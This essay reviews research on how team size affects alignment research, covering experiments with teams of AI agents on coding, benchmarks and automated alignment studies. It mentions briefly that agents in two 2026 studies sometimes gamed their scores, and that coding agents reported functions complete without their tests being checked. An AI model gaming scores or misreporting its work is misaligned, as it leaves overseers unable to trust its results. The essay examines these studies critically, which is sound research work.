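The time it takes to understand one another's work may partly explain why alignment researchers pursue separate directions. Suppose each of ten theorists produces one new framework a year, and a colleague needs a week to understand it. Keeping up would take each theorist nine weeks a year. With a hundred theorists, it would take 99 weeks a year. Most would have to ignore most of the others, and an observer would see a hundred people not building on one another's work, as Soares described.

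Nobody has shown that this is the cause. Soares blamed the size of the problem and the rarity of people with a promising intuition. Better summaries and textbooks would not help much if he is right, but they could help a great deal if the reading load is to blame. In that case, one person who spent a month on a good explanation might save a hundred others several days each. One commenter asked what all the leading alignment researchers would put in a jointly written textbook, and what they would agree everybody should know.

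Empirical researchers can often use a result without learning a new way of thinking. They can run a colleague's code on another model and see whether the finding holds. They still have to share tools and compare definitions, but the time they spend communicating should grow more slowly with team size than it does in conceptual work. This too is an inference from how the work is done. The closest evidence comes from mathematics, where Polymath's participants struggled to keep up with one another.

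Researchers who choose different directions can still repeat each other's work if they do not read each other. One critic of Soares's argument complained that alignment researchers like to reinvent ideas and formalise them in their own way, and that online forums reward them for doing so. Academic journals usually expect authors to build on published work. The critic believed that the field would have understood agency several years sooner if it had built on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. This claim is hard to check, but if it is even partly right, some of the field's separate directions are duplicates under different names.

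In empirical work, two teams are more likely to notice that they have run the same experiment, because they can compare models, data and results. Repetition is also more useful there than in the economists' example of two identical blueprints. If a company relies on a test to decide whether a model is safe to release, a second team that finds the test unreliable may prevent a serious mistake. The tenth repetition of a sound result adds much less and takes time from untried experiments.

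## Teams of AI agents on tasks with checkable answers

Researchers can compare team sizes directly with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as code and search. Researchers can give a job to one agent and the same job to five copies of it, repeat both several times, and keep every message. Abdel-Hamid thought such an experiment infeasible with software teams, and nobody can rerun the first Polymath project with ten people instead of 27.

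Agents also need little ramp-up time, as Trammell pointed out. Their communication cost is easy to count because language models read and write text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the companies that run them usually charge by the token.

These experiments compare large and small teams on identical work, which QSM and the studies of open-source projects could not do. They do not test Brooks's law, because the researchers fixed each team's size at the start and never added agents to a late job.

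### Speed on twenty coding tasks

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested whether teams of agents follow Amdahl's law. They gave teams of one to five agents a project of twenty small tasks, each to write one Python function. The project was a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data or a set of functions for drawing graphics. All agents in a team ran on the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2), and the researchers ran each combination five times.

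They also varied how many of the twenty functions had to be written one after another. In the first experiment, a program assigned the functions before the agents started, giving the whole chain of dependent functions to one agent. The table shows two upper limits on the speed-up from five agents, assuming every function takes equally long to write. The first comes from Amdahl's law and the second from the length of the chain.

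| Version of the project | Functions in the chain | Limit under Amdahl's law | Limit set by the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible | 2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Mixed | 10 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Serial | 16 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The limits differ because one agent could work through the chain while the others wrote the independent functions, as in Soares's model of alignment research.

As Amdahl's law predicts, teams gained most on the divisible projects, less on the mixed ones and almost nothing on the serial ones. The typical speed-up on divisible projects was about 2.2, significantly below Amdahl's limit. GPT-5.2 and Gemini accounted for most of the shortfall, and Claude's shortfall was small enough to be due to chance.

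Teams of agents finished serial projects only 1.13 times as fast as a single agent, on average, but used 5.8 times as many tokens. Idle agents kept sending messages, including some congratulating the agent that was still working.

### When agents divide the work themselves

In a second experiment, agents chose their own functions and told one another what they were doing. The median speed-up across all runs fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical team took about 14% longer than a single agent. The studies of open-source projects and laboratories did not find this kind of loss in total output.

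The agents overwrote one another's files, rewrote functions that teammates had finished, and started on functions before the ones they depended on were ready. The median number of failed tests during a run was 19, compared with 4 when a program divided up the work. In one run, three agents claimed the same function in the first round. One planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three.

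Larger teams also sent more messages and had more rounds in which an agent completed nothing. One agent reported for 13 rounds in a row that it was still blocked. One advantage of self-organising teams was that a fast agent could pick up work a slow one had not started. In a typical round, their slowest agent finished 1.4 seconds later than its teammates on average, compared with 2.6 seconds in teams with fixed assignments.

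The comparison probably makes the self-organising teams look better than they were. When a run did not finish within a set number of rounds, the researchers repeated it, and they left out runs that still failed. All 91 repeats involved self-organising teams. Agents in both experiments also reported their own functions as complete, and the system did not check that the code passed its tests.

However, the timings for the teams with fixed assignments don't include planning. The researchers had already split the project into twenty parts, written a specification and tests for each, and worked out which parts had to wait for others. On most real projects, somebody has to spend time on this. The first experiment therefore shows what agents can gain from a good plan when the time spent making it isn't counted.

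### Accuracy on a fixed budget

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a team of agents does better work than one agent with the same computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The teams in the main comparison had at most four agents.

The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents had no coordinator and reached agreement by discussion. The fourth combined a coordinator with some discussion. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team.

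| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing bugs in software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents. One could look into regulation and news, another into company filings and a third into the effect on operations, before the coordinator combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences of steps. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting, although the first two jobs were barely needed.

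Across all tasks and team structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. That average is little help in choosing a team, because it includes both an 81% gain and a 70% loss.

Because the total budget was fixed, each agent on a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. The results therefore show whether dividing a given amount of work among several agents improves the outcome. Someone with a deadline and plenty of money would give every agent a full budget, and might get a better result from a team that performed poorly under the fixed budget.

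Kim and colleagues also concluded that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This matched 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the command-line and bug-fixing tasks. However, the estimate behind the threshold is no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows for similarities among results from the same benchmark. That analysis still finds that tasks on which single agents do well are also easier for teams, but this does not show that extra agents stop helping above a threshold. The office tasks were also an exception, because the best team did slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time.

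In a smaller test, the researchers varied the number of agents from one to nine, using only two Gemini models. The weaker model did best with seven agents. With the stronger model, teams that relied on discussion peaked with fewer agents, and teams with a coordinator gained little from having more than five.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, also found a peak. They tested teams of one to eight agents, all running on the same model. The agents discussed each question for three rounds, speaking in turn, and then the first agent gave the answer. Each team answered 17 questions from each of six subjects in a standard multiple-choice test, and went through the full set three times.

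With the larger Qwen2.5 model, accuracy in abstract algebra rose from 61% with two agents (31 of 51 correct) to 73% with four (37 correct), then fell to 65% with eight (33 correct). That fall is only four answers, so it could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation in formal logic with the larger Llama-3.1 model, where accuracy dropped from 59% with one agent to 25% with eight, without rising first. The small versions of both models also tended to become less accurate with more agents.

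Li and colleagues claimed a peak only for systems in which at least two team sizes match or beat a single agent. This condition excludes systems whose performance declines from the second agent onwards, so the peak partly results from how they chose the cases. Their data better support the simpler conclusion that more discussion can make answers worse.

One algebra problem shows how this can happen. Three agents had to find every root of a polynomial among the numbers 0 to 4. They correctly tested 0 and 1. One agent then substituted 2 into a different polynomial, and the others accepted the result. By the last round, the agents were discussing the wrong polynomial. Nobody had tested 3 or 4, so they missed the root at 4.

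Longer conversations might also lower a model's accuracy simply because of their length. To test this, the researchers padded the shorter ones with neutral filler so that every team size had the same amount of text. The larger Qwen model's accuracy still rose and then fell as teams grew, so length alone doesn't explain the decline.

### Communication cost in tokens

In these discussions, every agent read everything written before its turn. A team of *n* agents writes 3*n* messages in three rounds, and the number of times an agent reads an earlier message is

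3*n*(3*n* − 1)/2.

This is Brooks's count of pairs applied to messages instead of people. The table leaves out the final answer.

| Agents | Messages written | Readings of earlier messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 12 | 66 |
| 8 | 24 | 276 |

Eight agents write eight times as much as one but read 92 times as much. Li and colleagues report that token use grew with the square of team size. When Polymath's participants tried to read every comment, their total reading grew in the same way.

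A different structure can reduce the amount of reading. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a single agent needed about 7 turns to finish a task. Teams whose agents worked separately needed 11 turns in total, teams that discussed their work needed 26, and teams with a coordinator needed 28. Teams with both a coordinator and discussion needed 44 turns and succeeded slightly less often than a single agent. Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve in which the number of turns grows roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7. It is unclear how much of that growth comes from size alone, because structure made such a large difference to teams of the same size.

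In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) measured token use on longer jobs by having teams of 1 to 32 Kimi K2 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop and a library catalogue. The number of tokens per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents, then rose. The researchers called team sizes around eight efficient.

That conclusion depends on an odd measure, tokens per agent. Suppose one agent builds the shop with 100,000 tokens, while eight agents use 50,000 each. Tokens per agent have halved, but the total has quadrupled to 400,000. In the real data, the total rose with every increase in the number of agents, so one agent used the fewest tokens. A team of eight could still be worth the extra tokens if it finished sooner or built a better shop, but tokens per agent doesn't measure speed or quality.

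Wu and colleagues then tried an arrangement based on Brooks's surgical team. A coordinator split up the job, assigned the parts to specialists and assembled their work. The specialists communicated with each other only when one part depended on another. This arrangement matched other ways of organising agents fairly closely in quality and tokens used, but took longer. A coordinator that handles most of the communication can easily become a bottleneck.

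The arrangement also leaves out what Brooks cared about most, a surgeon who designs and writes the program. The coordinator here mainly manages, and a specialist may do the design. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of ordinary hierarchy, and provides little evidence on whether one person or agent should do the central work.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

When several people answer a question separately and agree, each answer adds some evidence. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes, and their agreement may be much weaker evidence. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) estimates how many independent agents a team is equivalent to.

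They borrowed a formula from survey research, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers. Let ρ (rho) measure how strongly agents agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. A team of *N* agents is then worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With ρ at 0.5, for example, ten agents are worth 1.8. Agreement can also change with the size of the team, so the researchers set ρ equal to *cN*^(−β). Here *c* sets the level of agreement, and β determines how quickly it falls as agents join. If β is zero, the team can never be worth more than 1/*c* agents, however large it grows.

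The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in teams of up to 30. The agents first answered separately, then revised their answers twice. Before each revision, agents in the debate condition saw everyone's previous answers, while agents in another condition saw only their own. On GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems with awkward numbers, the fitted values were *c* = 0.57 and β = 0.014 for debate, and *c* = 0.34 and β = 0.252 for agents that revised alone. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the values for debate were *c* = 0.85 and β = 0.

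With 30 agents debating the arithmetic problems, ρ is 0.57 × 30^(−0.014), or about 0.54. The team is equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.54), or about 1.8, independent agents. The table gives results for other team sizes.

| Agents | Arithmetic, debate | Arithmetic, revising alone | Multiple choice, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 1.2 |

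These figures measure how varied the answers are, which is not quite the same as measuring shared error. If thirty agents all give the right answer, the formula counts them as one, even though none of them made an error. Stronger models gave even less varied answers. A larger Qwen model had a *c* of 0.96 on the multiple-choice questions, and some of that agreement must come from being right more often.

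Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore also measured whether agents were right and wrong on the same questions. By that measure, even the agents that revised alone hit a fixed ceiling on the arithmetic problems. Their answers were more varied, but much of the variety was among the wrong ones.

A team that votes can choose the correct answer even when most of its agents are wrong, if their wrong answers vary enough. Suppose six of 30 agents give the correct number and the other 24 each give a different wrong one. The correct answer wins with a fifth of the votes. If ten of the 24 give the same wrong number instead, that number wins.

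Voting after revision raised accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 10% to between 26% and 28%, but debate had little to do with the gain. Accuracy rose 16.4 percentage points when agents debated and 18.2 when they revised alone. The two methods were within five points of each other on all three sets of questions in the study. The researchers also showed some agents answers to unrelated questions, and on the arithmetic problems the variety of these agents' answers grew with team size in the same way as when agents revised alone. Debating agents used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens as agents revising alone, so nearly all of this communication was wasted.

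Mixing models helped somewhat. Teams drawn equally from Qwen, Llama and Ministral had a *c* of 0.35 on the arithmetic problems, which raises the ceiling from about 1.8 independent agents to 2.9, still very little for a team of thirty. Mixing can also bring in weaker members. In a preliminary test by Kim and colleagues on web searches, mixed teams with a coordinator did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams of the strongest model alone, while mixed teams that used discussion did 2 points better.

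### How agents might change human teams

If people direct agents, better agents could also change the best size for the human team. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, makes this argument with a theoretical model. A job consists of *E* decisions, and an agent can't infer what people want for some share of them, ν (nu). People have to make those decisions themselves. They also split up the job, check the agents' output and correct mistakes, and each of these takes time in proportion to the size of the job. Total human effort is

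(ν + *a*)*E*,

where *a* combines the last three kinds of work. Better agents lower *a*, but as long as people have any of this work left, a job twice as large still takes twice the human effort. In one simulation with ν at 0.3, a better agent reduced human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision. This only works out what the model implies, since the simulation contains no real people or agents.

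Liang argues that the best team size falls as agents improve, because each person gets more done and so gives colleagues more to coordinate. In the earlier example, where each colleague takes up 2% of a person's time, output peaks with 25 or 26 people. If agents multiply everyone's output by ten, and each colleague then takes up 5% of a person's time because there is more to review, output peaks with 10 or 11 people. Progress need not slow, because the smaller team still produces about four times as much as the larger one did before.

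The result depends on coordination growing with output, which may not happen if software can do most of the checking. Liang treats ν as fixed in the main argument, but acknowledges that an agent that learns during a job could need less and less direction.

### From agents to people

The findings on serial work are the most likely to apply to people. Neither a person nor an AI agent can finish testing a function that calls another function until someone has written the second one. Human teams can also make mistakes like those of the self-organising agents, as when two people start the same task or edit the same file. They may make them less often, though, because people who work together for months can agree on habits that prevent them.

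Experiments with copies of one model probably overstate how much human researchers would duplicate each other's work. Ten researchers have read different books and made different mistakes, so their answers should be more independent than those of ten copies. They can still share a blind spot if they all trained in the same field, as Soares feared about the first generation of alignment researchers. No one has used the same formula to compare a team of researchers with a team of agents, so the size of the difference is unknown.

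In other respects, results from agents understate the difficulties of large human teams. A new copy does not need a month of teaching or time to win its colleagues' trust, and it does not leave dull tasks to others in favor of interesting ones. Motivation therefore cannot explain the low value of the thirty debating agents, although it may partly explain why people pull less hard on a rope in a large group.

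The best team sizes of four, seven or eight agents are a poor guide to how many people to hire. They changed with the task, the model and the measure, and coordinating agents is very different from coordinating people. Agents exchange messages in seconds, while people may lose half a day to a meeting, but people also know when to skip a message.

A closer test of Brooks's law would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could start many identical teams on a long coding job, add two agents to each team in a randomly chosen half at the midpoint, and compare finish dates. Nobody has managed to do this with human teams. The new agents would have to read the existing code and conversation, so the experiment would measure part of the time lost to ramp-up.

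Most of these tasks were also short and well specified. The multiple-choice questions had an answer key, and the coding agents had a specification and tests for every function. If five agents write five versions of a function, the tests can show which ones work, but conceptual research has no such tests.

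## Parallel AI agents doing alignment research

In 2026, researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme published two studies in which teams of AI agents did alignment research. In both, software scored every method the agents tried, so they could work for days without waiting for a person to judge their ideas.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, about weak-to-strong supervision. In this problem, a small model teaches a larger, more capable one, and the researcher tries to make the larger model outperform its teacher. The small model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

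The models had to pick the better of two chat responses. The agents could use the small model's judgements and anything the larger model already knew, but they had no correct answers to train on. Their score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score is the score the larger model gets when it learns from correct answers. Suppose that score is 80% and the teacher gets 60%. A student that gets 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25.

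Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

The comparison favored the agents. Assuming eight-hour days, the two authors worked 112 hours in total, a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit as often as they liked and see their score on the test data each time, which probably inflated their score of 0.97. On two other tasks, the agents' best method scored 0.94 for checking mathematics and 0.47 for checking code, the latter about double the human-tuned result. Another of their leading methods worked on mathematics but made results worse on code.

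Wen and colleagues also tried one leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspected they had measured the production model's preferences too crudely. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe the tested method as the agents' best, but the study identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, which was not the top score. The top method might have done better or worse.

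### Nine agents with and without directions

Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents to see whether agents needed help dividing the work. In one team, each agent got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight than others, and chose its own experiments. The other team got no directions. Agents could post findings on a forum and download one another's code.

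The team with directions improved much faster and finished with a higher score. The other team soon settled on a few similar ideas, though Anthropic reports that it still scored almost three times as high as the two authors.

Wen and colleagues measured this convergence with Shannon entropy. They had Claude sort each idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. If *p* is the share of agents working in a family, the entropy in bits is the sum over all families of

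−*p* log₂ *p*.

The table shows how this works for nine agents. The last column, 2 raised to the entropy, gives the number of equally popular families that would have the same entropy.

| Where the nine agents are working | Entropy (bits) | Equally popular families |
|---|---|---|
| One in each of nine families | 3.17 | 9 |
| Three in each of three families | 1.58 | 3 |
| Seven in one family, one in each of two others | 0.99 | 2 |
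| All in one family | 0 | 1 |

Counting the families would give three for both middle rows, even though seven of the nine agents in the third row are working on much the same thing. In the experiment, entropy fell quickly in the team without directions, as its agents concentrated on self-training and a few other families. It stayed higher in the team with directions.

Agents without directions could read about each other's work and still converged, so communication alone did not prevent duplication. The shared forum may even have encouraged convergence by showing every agent the same early success.

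Wen and colleagues report only one team of each kind, so the evidence is weaker than the size of the effect suggests. They calculated the uncertainty in the entropy as if the nine agents were independent, but the agents read each other's findings. The directions also came from people and may have contained good ideas. A third team, with one shared direction for all nine agents, would have helped separate the value of varied directions from the value of the ideas in them.

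During development, Wen and colleagues found that more detailed guidance made agents do worse. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, many were again about self-training, and agents wasted time on ideas that sounded good but did not work. Agents also did worse when they followed a fixed sequence of steps than when they planned their own work. They shared findings best when each had a local copy of everything the team had found. Keyword search worked less well because it returned only what an agent already knew to look for. Wen and colleagues did not run any of these comparisons at full scale.

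### Five agents on each of ten failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten common failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (users tricking a model into answering harmful requests). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to train it out of a small model.

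Four other agents first wrote a survey of earlier research. The five agents then proposed methods, each limited to about half an hour of training on one chip. They posted their results and code on a forum, and a leaderboard ranked every method.

A method's score was the geometric mean, across three to five benchmarks, of the share of the possible improvement it achieved. A method that closed 16%, 25% and 40% of the gap to perfection on three benchmarks would score about 25%. If just one of the three showed no improvement, the score would be zero. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, though it could miss a drop of about ten percentage points.

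For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Agents in both studies sometimes gamed the score, so people still had to check the winning methods.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The researchers wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

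But the researchers never saw how their proposals performed and could not revise them, because others implemented them, while the agents learned from one attempt after another. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical error of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a direct comparison and that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

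### Breadth and performance

Chen and colleagues concluded that the breadth of the agents' ideas did not track their performance. The entropy of the ideas stayed roughly flat or fell slightly during a run, while the score rose. However, they plotted the best score so far, which can never fall, so it would have risen whatever happened to breadth. They also found that teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, before most of them had settled on one type of method. That could mean breadth helps, or just that the easy gains come first.

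A better test is to give teams different amounts of variety and compare their results. Chen and colleagues did this for jailbreaks, running each of three setups seven times. Some teams got no human idea, some got one that all five agents shared, and some got five different ones. All three setups did about equally well, with the teams given no human idea slightly ahead.

Giving the agents different ideas made their methods more varied only at first. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits of entropy, out of a possible 3, compared with 1.5 for teams with a shared idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, or four per agent. In the second half, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits.

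In a larger comparison, 30 runs that each started from one human proposal did about as well as 30 that started without one. This shows that the agents did not need a person to choose their direction. They may still have needed human ideas, because every run began with a survey of research done by people.

### Whether the forum helped

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using sycophancy as the test case. The table gives the best score after 150 methods.

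| What the agents had | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.3% |
| No forum or leaderboard | 17.1% |
| No internet and no literature survey | 20.7% |
| A survey written in advance, but no internet | 29.4% |

The table is weak evidence that the forum helped. Each row is a single run, and when Chen and colleagues repeated a condition, the results varied by more than the gaps between rows. Agents who could not see one another's results scored about six points lower than agents with everything, but agents with a ready-made survey and no internet scored about six points higher. If the first difference shows that communication helped, the second should show that internet access did harm, which is hard to believe.

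### Why directions helped in April but not in August

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In April, directions kept the agents' work varied for much of the run, and the team did better. In August, the variety disappeared almost at once. A varied start brought no lasting benefit in the jailbreak experiment, but the experiment could not test the effect of lasting variety.

The instructions may explain why the variety lasted among the April agents but not the August agents. The April agents got a vague area to explore, while the August agents each got a complete proposal, which they had to implement faithfully before improving it or moving on. Once all five had tried their proposals, they could see on the leaderboard which had worked best, and they had little reason to keep working on the others.

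The problems also differed. Researchers already know fairly good ways to reduce jailbreaks, and every team received a survey describing them, so converging on one of them may have been sensible. Weak-to-strong supervision had no comparable standard solution, and the family of approaches that the April agents gravitated toward was apparently not the best. Chance could also explain some of the difference, since the April result comes from one team of each kind.

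In *Athanor* (October 2026), four agents looked for better ways to train a language model after its initial training. Within an hour, all four were using the same public dataset. They later tried alternatives, which scored lower, so the early choice may have been right. The agents also built on one another's work, and every new record score after hour 21 combined training done by several agents. But they rarely checked whether the answers in their data were correct, and more copies of the same model would probably also fail to check.

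*AReaL-RSI* (2026) gives some support to the April result. Its agents wrote programs for graphics chips and tried to make each one run faster. When agents shared results and had specialised roles, their programs took 1.3% to 33.9% less time to run than those by agents who only shared results, and 1.9% to 27.5% less than those by agents who worked independently. A role may keep agents working on different things for longer than a starting idea does, because it still applies after the first results come in.

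Researchers could test these explanations by giving teams vague directions, detailed proposals or lasting roles on the same problem, with several runs of each.

Neither Anthropic study compared teams of different sizes on the same task, so neither can show how much a tenth agent would have added. Chen and colleagues used teams of eight and twelve in other experiments, but on different tasks. One team of twelve worked for a week on a model with 72 billion parameters. It found its best method 80 hours before the end, and none of its 112 later submissions were better. Returns clearly diminished over time, but a team of six might have stopped improving sooner, later or at the same point.

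### When coordination is scarcer than researchers

In July 2026, Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, argued that the models economists use to forecast automated research leave out "parallelization technology", his term for anything that helps people or agents divide research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. His example is software that runs a team of agents. The vague directions in the April experiment would be another example, one that takes very little effort to produce.

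In Trammell's model, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of coordinating them. If *P* is the number of researchers that current methods can put to use, one way to add this to the Jones model is to make the rate of progress proportional to

min(*L*, *P*)^λ × *A*^(1−β),

where *L* is the number of researchers and *A* the level of technology, as before. Suppose λ is 1, there are 1,000 agents, and current methods can use 200 of them. If the number of agents grows to 10,000 and better software raises *P* to 220, research speeds up by 10% instead of tenfold.

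Trammell is mainly interested in a possible feedback loop. Once AI systems can do all of AI research, they might find better algorithms, which would allow more AI researchers to run on the same chips and find still better algorithms. In the standard model, progress keeps accelerating if algorithms have historically improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown. Trammell agrees that there will be no such explosion on a fixed stock of chips if algorithms have improved more slowly than that. If they have improved faster, he thinks the outcome also depends on *P*:

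- If coordination improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result holds.
- If coordination improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research effort, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If coordination improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

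He gives two reasons why *P* is finite. Researchers have to find plans that do not overlap and learn from one another's results, and some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. The Anthropic studies largely avoided this second limit by using small models. With half an hour of training per method, an agent could in principle train 96 methods one after another in 48 hours. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only when a model has worked on a task for days. If each test took two days, an agent could run only one in the same 48 hours.

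Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has so far usually been a bigger constraint on research than coordination. He also expects agents to be much easier to coordinate than people. He thinks developers could eventually make teams of agents more varied in their thinking than human teams, though today they are much less varied. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it.

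The model adds the ceiling that the power law lacks, but it leaves out Brooks's law. In the model, researchers beyond the ceiling contribute nothing but do not slow down the others, whereas the self-organising coding agents did slow each other down. The ceiling is also unrealistically sharp. The two-hundredth agent is as useful as λ allows and the next is useless, whereas real teams probably lose efficiency gradually. Nobody has measured *P* for any field, so the three cases describe what to look for, but it is unclear which is likely.

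### Experiments with growing teams

Trammell proposed an experiment to find the number of agents beyond which additional ones mostly repeat work or get in each other's way. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. They could also test whether better coordination software changes that number.

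He stressed that the design must separate the effects of crowding from the growing difficulty of the problem. Giving every team the same fixed period does not do this by itself. If a hundred agents quickly make the easy improvements, they spend the rest of the time on hard ones and may look inefficient even if they coordinate perfectly. Also measuring how long each team takes to reach the same score would help, because every team would then have to make the same amount of progress.

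Several groups have run parts of such an experiment. A few months before Trammell's proposal, *AIRA_2* (2026) fitted a formula for the performance of *N* research agents after time *t*:

100*g*/(*g* + 1), where *g* = α log(γ*t* + 1) log(β*N* + 1).

α, β and γ are constants estimated from the data (this β is unrelated to the Jones model). If β is 1, going from 9 agents to 99 doubles *g*. If *g* was 1 with 9 agents, doubling it raises performance from 50 to 67.

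The formula fitted the measurements closely, but it cannot settle Trammell's question. The researchers chose it so that returns would diminish and performance would approach 100 with enough agents, however little time they had. It therefore rules out in advance both a ceiling below 100 and a team size beyond which adding agents lowers performance.

*Agensh* (September 2026) covers by far the largest range of team sizes. Its agents had six hours to reproduce existing software, and tests checked the result. On one program, pandoc, a single agent passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 agents passed 50.9%, and 1,024 passed 55.1%. Each doubling up to 128 agents added about 2.4 percentage points on average, and each doubling after that added about 1.4. The tests left at the end were probably the hardest, so the decline in gains per doubling combines the two effects that Trammell wanted to separate. Reproducing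 a finished program is also well-specified work, because the original shows exactly what the copy must do.

The October study *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) comes closer to his example, but with far fewer agents. Four agents working in parallel beat one on three of four tasks, by 21% on one of them. They brought no gain on the fourth, nanochat-autoresearch, which involves training a small language model. Letting agents communicate helped on some tasks but did not stop progress from levelling off. In one test, a communicating team that continued for 30 more proposals per agent improved by only 1.4%.

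The study's remedy was to clear the agents' session histories periodically. On one task, a team that did this finished 15% ahead of parallel agents that kept theirs. Some of the slowdown may come from agents getting stuck in their own earlier thinking, rather than from crowding or a shortage of ideas. An experiment that tracked only the number of agents would miss this cause.

### Research without an automatic score

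Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for the April study because it has a single, objective measure of success, but acknowledged that most alignment problems are not as neat. Chen and colleagues also warned that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Both studies cover empirical work that software can grade.

Even there, agents can only be as useful as the score is informative. In one of the August experiments, three teams of eight agents tried to reduce jailbreaks, each team using only one benchmark. They proposed 1,188 methods in total, and every team improved on its own benchmark. When Chen and colleagues tested the winning methods on related benchmarks, the average change was close to zero. More agents would have found better ways to raise the same uninformative scores. Somebody first had to work out which combination of benchmarks captured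 the problem.

Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually help train agents to judge work that has no clear score, but those methods would have to work across many kinds of task. Wen and colleagues tried two chat methods on mathematics and code, and only one helped with both.

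Conceptual alignment research has no automatic score, so experts would have to judge it. One expert spending an hour on each of the 1,601 methods that the August agents proposed would need 40 working weeks.
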